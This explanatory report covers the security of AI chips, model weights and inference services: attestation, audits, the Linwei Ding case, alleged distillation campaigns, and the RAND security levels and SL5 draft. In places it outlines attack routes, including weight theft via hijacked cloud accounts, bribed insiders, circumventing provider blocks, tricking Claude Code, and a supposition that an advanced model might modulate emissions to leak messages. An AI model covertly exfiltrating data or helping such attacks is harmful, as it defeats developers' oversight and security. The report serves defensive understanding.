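# Cybersecurity of AI chips, model weights and AI services as a basis for public trust

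## What has to be protected, and what counts as evidence that it is

AI cybersecurity protects three things from theft, tampering and spying: the chips that run AI systems, the weights of a model (the learned numbers that make it up), and the services through which people use models over a network. Chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) tell governments and customers that they protect these things well. Officials choose suppliers partly because of those claims, and ordinary users share private information with chatbots, but few people in either group can check whether the claims are true.

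### Chips, weights and conversations

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. If somebody has tampered with one, everything that runs on it is in doubt. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) designed a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a wireless device that has an AI accelerator, and used it to leak the weights of four models over a concealed channel. The experiment makes the threat credible, but a small wireless device is very different from a data-centre GPU, and the experiment does not show whether anyone has carried out such an attack on the chips that serve large models.

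The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic. Anyone who copies those numbers can run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in GPU memory, notes that training takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, while a thief can offer the finished model to customers for almost nothing. Theft could also endanger the public. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some safeguards are separate filters that block certain questions and answers, and a thief who ran the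 stolen weights on other machines could leave out those filters.

An attacker can also alter model weights without stealing them. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone may download. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers three attackers who could swap in a doctored file: a dishonest maintainer, someone who has hijacked a publishing account, and someone positioned between a download site and its user. The researchers ran part of their work on consumer hardware.

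An AI service has to protect its users' conversations. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, found that 20% use chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support, and that 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. A leak could therefore expose a diagnosis or an employer's plans. Inference providers, which charge a fee to run models that others trained, also receive users' prompts.

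### The path of one prompt

Suppose somebody uses their phone to ask a chatbot about a biopsy result. The phone encrypts the question, so the networks along the way carry only scrambled text. In an ordinary service, the provider's server then decrypts the question and passes it to the machine that will answer it. From then on, the question is readable text on computers that the person doesn't control.

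*Security Model*, the documentation for a private service that the AI company Cohere sells, lists four parties who could read a prompt in a conventional set-up: the firm that supplies the machines, whoever runs the software that loads the model, the model's owner, and the operator of the service. The machine supplier has the most power because it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several customers, and can use it to read anything in the computer's memory.

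The weights go to the same machine as the user's question. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights stay encrypted in storage until a key management service releases the key. The main processor then sends both the question and the weights to the accelerator, which has to process them unencrypted because the two companies judged existing techniques for computing on encrypted data too immature for models of this size. The user's secret and the developer's secret are therefore both on one chip, which may belong to neither of them.

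Software attacks can target any of these machines. A flaw in the hypervisor may let one customer break into another's virtual machine, and a debugging feature left on in the accelerator may expose the contents of its memory. Someone with administrator access may not need a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy that governs the key, and decrypts the weights. A dishonest administrator could do the same.

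Physical attacks require physical access to the server. The attacker might read memory before its contents fade, measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or open the chip and probe it. A model in use is more exposed to these attacks than one in training. Training tends to happen on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, whereas *CloakLM* notes that developers serve the finished model from rented accelerators in shared and scattered data centres, where the same weights stay in place for millions of requests.

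An attack can start at a supplier, before there are any prompts to steal. Someone who has broken into the company that makes a hypervisor can plant malicious code in it, and someone with access to a delivery can alter the hardware before it reaches the data centre. The cloud provider may then install the compromised product in good faith.

Confidential computing is the main technical defence against the owner or operator of the machine. The hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while the processor is working on it, so the operator cannot read it. The protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), may be part of a processor or a whole virtual machine. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a report on the code and configuration to show outsiders what is running inside. A phone can check this report before encrypting a question so that only the TEE can decrypt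 it. The research institute RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for model weights that need one of the top two of its five security levels.

### Trust and trustworthiness

All of this is meant to support trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished from trustworthiness in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Trust is an attitude that people give or withhold, while trustworthiness depends on whether the person or institution being trusted is honest, competent and reliable. People often misjudge trustworthiness. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents mistrusted a sound measles vaccine. O'Neill advises asking how people can place trust well rather than how to raise it, which usually means judging a particular claim by a particular party.

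Pollsters measure attitudes toward AI because attitudes are easy to measure. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Yet 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of that question had changed.

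O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, had already noticed this pattern in other fields. People tell pollsters that they mistrust an institution but keep relying on it. Where they have alternatives, she thought, their conduct is a better guide to their trust than their answers. Chatbots are easier to avoid than tap water, so by her reasoning the rise in use is some evidence of trust, though it may only mean that people find the tools useful enough to accept the risk. The survey measures a mood about AI in general, and 71% of Americans could be wrong, in either direction, about whether a given provider keeps its users' conversations private.

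O'Neill also requires that non-experts be able to use the evidence, which is difficult in a field as technical as this one. A patient who signs an incomprehensible consent form learns nothing from it about the surgeon, even if the surgeon is good. She rejected the easier approach, which she called "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

### Five kinds of evidence and who must be believed

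Much of the writing on what should count as evidence of a company's security comes from people who produce such evidence for a living. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. The ranking may well be right, but three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells audits and security testing to AI developers. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

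The easiest evidence to produce is the company's own statement, which the public has to take on trust. Some statements are still worth more than others. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early report on how developers could back up their promises, centres on "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out false and that evidence can bear on. Unlike "We take security seriously", the statement "We delete prompts within 30 days" is verifiable, because a single older prompt on a server would refute it. The report also points out that airline passengers rely on aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around them, and that manufacturers' publicity matters little.

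A company can instead let an auditor examine its defences under a confidentiality agreement. There is a strong case for this, because a full public description of the defences around a model would help a thief. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide such audits into four levels by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. A first-level audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor relies heavily on the company's written assurances and would miss any deliberate concealment. A second-level audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gathers direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

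They would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The public would then have to trust the auditor and, at the lower levels, the company too. Audit certificates such as SOC 2 also give the public a conclusion without most of the supporting detail.

Publishing an audit report helps, because readers can at least see what the auditor examined. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Google hired the security firm in the spring of 2025 to review selected aspects of Private AI Compute, which provides cloud computing power for AI features on mobile devices. The review took ten consultants and 100 person-days, including 20 days on encryption and attestation between servers, 44 on other components such as the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and 15 on the public summary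 itself (NCC Group, 2025). An expert can use these figures to judge what the firm had time to examine.

Readers must still believe that NCC Group was competent and candid with a paying client, and that Google is running the system NCC Group reviewed. The second assumption soon becomes unreliable. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. Google called NCC Group's approval of its design a "foundational step" and promised more ways to check the system independently later.

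Outsiders who test a system uninvited owe the company nothing. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Aumasson and Merino showed that some tools for building secure enclaves, a form of TEE, were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware. The public has to trust the testers at first, but other researchers can repeat the work, and a successful break is hard to dispute. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because it covers only what the testers tried. Outsiders are also mostly limited to testing what the company sells to the public. They can send planted secrets to a service and watch for leaks, but they cannot lawfully try to steal a developer's weights without permission.

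The remaining kind of evidence is proof that the user's own device can check through attestation. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic says it wants its users' trust to be "cryptographically guaranteed". But O'Neill said in 2002, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," and added that every guarantee is incomplete and rests on trust in someone further back.

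Cohere publishes a list of what customers must trust when they rely on attestation for its private service. They need not trust Cohere or the cloud provider to keep their prompts secret, but they must trust Intel or AMD for the main processor, Nvidia for the GPU, Intel for the service that checks the attestation, and some closed-source firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. Cohere also acknowledges that certain physical attacks and leaks through side effects such as timing remain possible. Attestation therefore improves confidentiality by removing the need to trust the companies with the most direct access to the prompts, but it does not guarantee it.

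Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the running version came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the code separately and compare the results. Hardly any phone owners will do these checks, so the rest will depend on the few researchers who do, and on hearing from them if something is wrong.

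Of the three assets, user conversations benefit most from attestation. A user's phone can check the machine that will receive a question, but it cannot check whether the developer left an unprotected backup of the weights elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that such a backup could defeat the whole scheme. The chip is harder still to verify, because the hardware being checked signs the attestation report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering, but only at the highest of their four levels.

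## What has been taken from AI companies so far

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a closed model's weights (weights that the developer keeps to itself), and none appears to have come to light in the year since. Intruders and insiders have taken other things from AI companies, including chip designs, emails and customers' data. US officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models by asking them millions of questions, which requires no break-in.

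### The record on weights

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A developer who does notice may prefer not to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues add that AI companies cannot see governments' classified intelligence about threats. A government could therefore know of a theft that the victim has missed.

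The size of model weight files helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes in size and would take more than four hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Someone monitoring the network could notice a transfer that large, but a thief could make it less conspicuous by spreading the copying over weeks.

Weights can also get out without a theft. Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all deliberately published the weights of some models. In March 2023, when Meta was sharing the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers it had approved, someone leaked them on the message board 4chan. Either way, nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But a deliberate release isn't evidence of how good a company's defences are, and the LLaMA leak mainly showed that Meta had given the file to too many people to keep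 it private.

The closest incidents to a theft of model weights since December 2025 may be two break-ins at Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes both. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, a criminal group took account and billing information along with "secrets", the credentials that let people and programs sign in to other systems. In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used that access to reach the machines a day later. They accessed internal data, payment records, datasets and "other AI-related data".

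That last phrase could refer to the weights of models that customers had adapted for their own use, or only to test results. Fireworks said it had notified the affected customers, and they may know more. One of them, the software company Notion, then had to warn some of its own users, who may never have heard of Fireworks.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of information about the machines that train models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

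The files described the design of Google's TPU chips and its GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. They also covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia. While still employed by Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

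According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China. In early December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google did not learn until the end of that month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. The company then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before.

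For the security of model weights, the most worrying part of the case is how long the theft went undetected. Ding had legitimate access to the files, and news of his other job seems to have done more to expose him than any alarm. However, two thousand pages are much easier to take out unnoticed than two terabytes of model weights.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official said in the Justice Department's release that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because, Reuters reported, prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble",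 according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

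In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

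The public knows all this because prosecutors had to present their evidence in court, where Ding's lawyers could challenge it. Half of the charges failed. Nobody has yet tested the government's much larger accusation, about distillation, in a comparable way.

### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique that trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to make them faster and cheaper to run. Academics also distil commercial models for research.

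A company that wants to distil a rival's model usually starts with a model of its own that already handles language well. Its engineers write many prompts covering the skills they want, such as fixing software or drafting contracts. They send the prompts to the rival's service and save the answers. Then they throw out the bad answers, which is easy for computer code because they can run it and see whether it works. They train their own model on the remaining prompts and answers.

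The student learns one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Given a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program takes the probability *p* that the student assigned to the teacher's actual next token and computes a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is about 2.3 if *p* is 10% and about 0.7 if *p* is 50%. The program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next token. After enough examples, the student answers much as the teacher would, at least on questions similar to those in the training set.

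A developer can distill its own model more effectively than an outsider can, because it can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible next tokens. Those probabilities carry more information than the one token the teacher produced. An outsider who buys answers usually gets only the text.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer at the centre of the American accusations, reported in January 2025 that about 800,000 examples were enough to pass much of the reasoning skill of its R1 model to smaller models. The examples included R1's written reasoning as well as its final answers.

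A model's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Partly for that reason, several American developers hide their models' full reasoning from users, but this does not always work. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI's service compacts long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

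### The accusation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

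Much of the advisory concerns how the companies allegedly got access. American developers restrict use from China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers that strip out information about the user, and a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations". They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

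American developers had published figures of their own in February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed, so the individual accounts may not have looked suspicious. Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Suspicion of DeepSeek dates back to at least 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people they believed to be linked to the company drawing large volumes of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security, another legal publication.

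Large-scale distillation likely took place, since several companies and three agencies have alleged it. But the accusations may not be independent, because the companies hold the logs and the agencies may have relied on them. The companies also have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese competitors.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights. These look like compilation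 errors that don't undermine the main charge, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully.

The claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' work is harder to assess. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from American models would be far less than 1% of the total. But a small amount of excellent data late in training can matter a great deal, as DeepSeek's own 800,000 examples showed, so volume alone can't establish how much the companies relied on their rivals' models. The agencies have a stronger case that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million would be misleading if it left out the cost of acquiring such data.

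China rejected the charges the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quoted the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext.

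### Is distillation theft?

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the American agencies call it legitimate and useful in their first paragraph. But that doesn't make every use of it legitimate. Google can distil Gemini without anyone's permission, but a competitor that opens thousands of accounts under false names to do it needs permission and knows it would not get it.

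Even so, "theft" is a poor description of most of what the agencies allege. Ding took documents that Google had tried to keep secret, whereas a distiller collects answers that the developer sells to anyone with an account. American trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain that information. A developer would struggle to argue that answers it had sent to millions of customers were secret. Its terms of use may forbid customers to train competing models on those answers, but breaking those terms is primarily a breach of contract.

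The agencies' wording reflects this. They say the companies gained "unauthorized access" and so violated the developers' terms of use. "Unauthorized access" is close to the language of computer-crime law, and using false accounts and evading blocks may well justify the phrase. The case for calling it theft is stronger where a company extracts a model's hidden reasoning, because the developer was at least trying to keep that secret.

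It matters whether a model was stolen or distilled, because only the theft of its weights means the developer's security failed. In distillation, the service works as designed, but for a customer the developer didn't want. A developer could therefore truthfully tell the public that nobody had ever broken into its systems, even though a rival had copied much of what its model can do.

Defenses against distillation can also make a service less trustworthy for other customers. To spot distillers, the agencies recommend that developers look for unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use. Some of this is difficult for a provider that promises not to read or keep its customers' prompts. The agencies also recommend "subtly" altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training. Any such system will sometimes suspect an honest customer, who will then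 get worse answers without being told.

Neither measure would stop a company from buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to close than direct attacks. The developer would see only normal use by ordinary customers.

### Are weights still worth guarding?

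If rivals can copy a model by querying it, a developer might question whether to spend heavily on protecting the weights, especially since copying can be fast. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3, which, according to Chan, was already gaining users in the United States by early September.

Open-weight models weaken the case for secrecy further. The best of them trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. But Gekker and colleagues warn that an adversary who stole weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That seems too high for a model already on sale, because a thief gains roughly the stolen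 model's lead over the best free one, which is currently a matter of months.

The argument fails for models that are not on sale. Outsiders cannot send questions to a model that the developer is still testing or has decided is too dangerous to release, so they cannot distil it. But its weights are a file that a thief could copy and run the same day. Theft of these models would also do the most harm.

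Theft would also help people who could never carry out a distillation campaign. A distiller needs a capable model to start from, skilled engineers and enough chips to train on, which for a Chinese company may mean smuggled ones. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough computing power to run them. A developer can also stop a distiller from collecting new answers by closing its accounts, but it has no way to stop a thief from using the stolen weights.

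The distilled model is also an imperfect copy. The student learns from the teacher's collected answers, and it may do badly on problems the distiller never asked about. Buyers may not notice these gaps at first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem as capable as American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The distiller also doesn't learn how the teacher was trained. That know-how, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, is a separate target for thieves. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the distiller has to start collecting answers again.

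An attacker who has a model's actual weights can calculate exactly how each change to a prompt affects the model's response, and use that to design prompts that get past the safeguards of the original service. The model's answers alone don't allow this calculation, and a copy distilled from them is a less accurate guide because its weights are different.

A distilled model may also lack the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic argues that this is likely, according to Fox News. This is plausible, since a company collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals, and any filters that run separately from the teacher stay on the developer's servers. But the loss of safeguards is a weak reason to fear distillation more than theft. Bengio and colleagues note that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards by retraining it, and a thief would have the original model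 rather than an imitation.

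## The RAND security levels and the SL5 standard

A developer needs very different defences to protect its model weights from a lone hacker than from a foreign intelligence service, and a company that claims "strong security" could mean protection against either. RAND (2024) tried to make such claims more precise in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers into five classes and sets out a security level for each. A task force of security specialists has since begun turning the highest level into a detailed standard.

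### Five attackers and 38 ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at frontier developers. Its researchers used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that a developer has failed to update. Others include bribery, planting a spy among job applicants and sending in soldiers. The list includes a vector if the researchers found evidence of its use in a real attack, if several experts reported secret cases of it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

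RAND defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money each can put into one operation. The weakest is roughly one person with limited skills, a few days and $1,000. The second is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The middle class is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. RAND also puts disloyal employees in this class, who have much less money but already have access. The two highest classes are mostly states. A standard operation by a leading state involves about 100 people, a year and $10 million. A top-priority one may involve 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of anything public.

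The experts then estimated each attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. RAND gives an armed break-in a score of 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker, 2 for a standard state operation and 4 for a top-priority one. Social engineering, or tricking staff into helping, scores 3 even for amateurs. For the strongest attacker, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5.

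In these scores, "success" means only that the attack brings the attacker closer to the weights. Each score covers a single attempt. If an attack has a 30% chance of working and the attacker can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

RAND used the scores to decide which security level each defence belongs to. If the weakest attacker to score above 1 on a vector is a criminal gang, for example, defences against that vector first appear at SL3. The researchers then adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion with the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

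| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; decoys to expose intruders; two independent layers of security |
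| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The independent layers are needed because RAND assumes that, from SL3 upwards, attackers will have some access or technique the company did not expect. If one layer fails, another should still hold.

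RAND is more cautious about SL5, the top level, than about SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

### A bribed employee at each level

A rival company might offer an engineer money for a copy of the weights. RAND notes that a recruiter can pose as anyone and choose a story to suit the target, so an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear that the leak will slow it down. Some people never realise they have taken a bribe, because the money comes as a fee for trying out a new product.

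Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, 4 for criminal gangs and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority operations. Under RAND's rule, defences against bribery therefore begin at SL3.

At SL1, an engineer who works with the weights can probably copy them. The company limits each person's access to what their job requires and keeps a log, so it may find out afterwards. At SL2, it also keeps the weights off laptops, logs every sensitive action and tracks copies across its network. Theft becomes riskier for the engineer, who still has legitimate access to the weights. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats that SL2 should stop, but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore truthfully claim SL2 and still have its best model stolen by an employee.

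At SL3, the engineer can use the weights only through software designed to make copying hard. Sensitive requests need more than one person's approval, automated systems look for unusual behaviour, and outside testers pose as a dishonest employee. This level should stop an insider like Linwei Ding.

SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so an engineer who defeats the software still faces a slow transfer. The company also bans phones and other devices near the machines and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. At SL5, nobody works with the machines unsupervised. The bribe could still work, but the rival would probably have to bribe the supervisor as well. The network that stores the weights has no connection to the outside world. The company also protects key staff personally, which matters if the rival turns from bribes to threats.

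### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together AI developers, data-centre operators, chipmakers and government security specialists. In March 2026 it published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not expect them to work at that level today.

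Six months is far too short to build a shielded data centre, so the draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Chips are the clearest case, because a chipmaker has to design security features into a processor before sending it to the factory, and a developer who asks for them after the chip goes on sale is too late. Staffing also takes time, because people must pass deep background checks before a company can let them near the weights. Thiergart and colleagues left most software measures, which a company can add faster, to later versions.

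The draft SL5 standard is mainly for a developer whose model can do AI research by itself. Such a model may be worth more at work inside the company than on sale to customers, so the developer could accept running it on a network with no internet connection. This avoids the problem that RAND described in 2024, but it also means that the draft does not cover public chatbots. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own description of its work, says that on the present course, AI that can automate AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

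The draft consists of 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues wrote them as additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue's controls often contain blanks. For example, a control might restrict an action to a group of people that the organisation must define. The additions, called an overlay, fill in some of those blanks and give further instructions. High-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they can see at once what SL5 would add. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer the reader to an existing NIST guide on supply chains.

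NIST is also writing overlays for AI. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2025), it reasoned that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software. NIST (2026) proposed assuming that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of protections. The SL5 standard is meant to start from a much higher baseline, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that handle secret information.

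### Guarding the data centre

Physical access to a machine is useful to a spy even if its data is encrypted. An intruder can leave behind a device that records a password the next time somebody types it, or a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. RAND found such a cable on sale for $180. In London, attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

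Attackers can also enter data centres by force. Robbers at a data facility in Chicago incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country. Neither group was after a model, but both got past the security in place. RAND nevertheless gives a military takeover a score of only 2 for the strongest states, because it would be costly and would probably provoke retaliation.

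The SL5 draft requires every machine and desk with access to the protected network to be in a "Red Zone", a space built to the rules US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised colleague. Wireless devices are forbidden. If an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked away.

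The draft requires shielding around the whole zone, and a second layer around the racks that process the protected models, to block electromagnetic emissions that an attacker could measure. The second layer has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues intended the shielding to stop spies, but they add that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to send out messages.

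The catalogue's control on unescorted access, PE-2(3), shows how the overlay works. NIST tells organisations to let people in without an escort only if they hold suitable authorisation, and lets them choose which kinds qualify. Thiergart and colleagues choose SenL-5, the highest of the task force's five staff clearances. They also require at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Anyone else, including a repair technician or an employee one clearance lower, needs a constant escort from a SenL-5 holder, and the company must log everything the escorted person does.

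To get that clearance, an employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company interviews the employee and their references, and repeats the screening every 13 months. But a private company can only use sources that are lawfully open to it, and the authors doubt that this is enough to catch a spy trained by a foreign state, so they suggest that developers may need the government's help. They also aren't sure how closely a company can monitor staff under privacy laws in California, where many frontier developers are based, or how to vet foreign employees to the same standard.

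### Limiting what can leave

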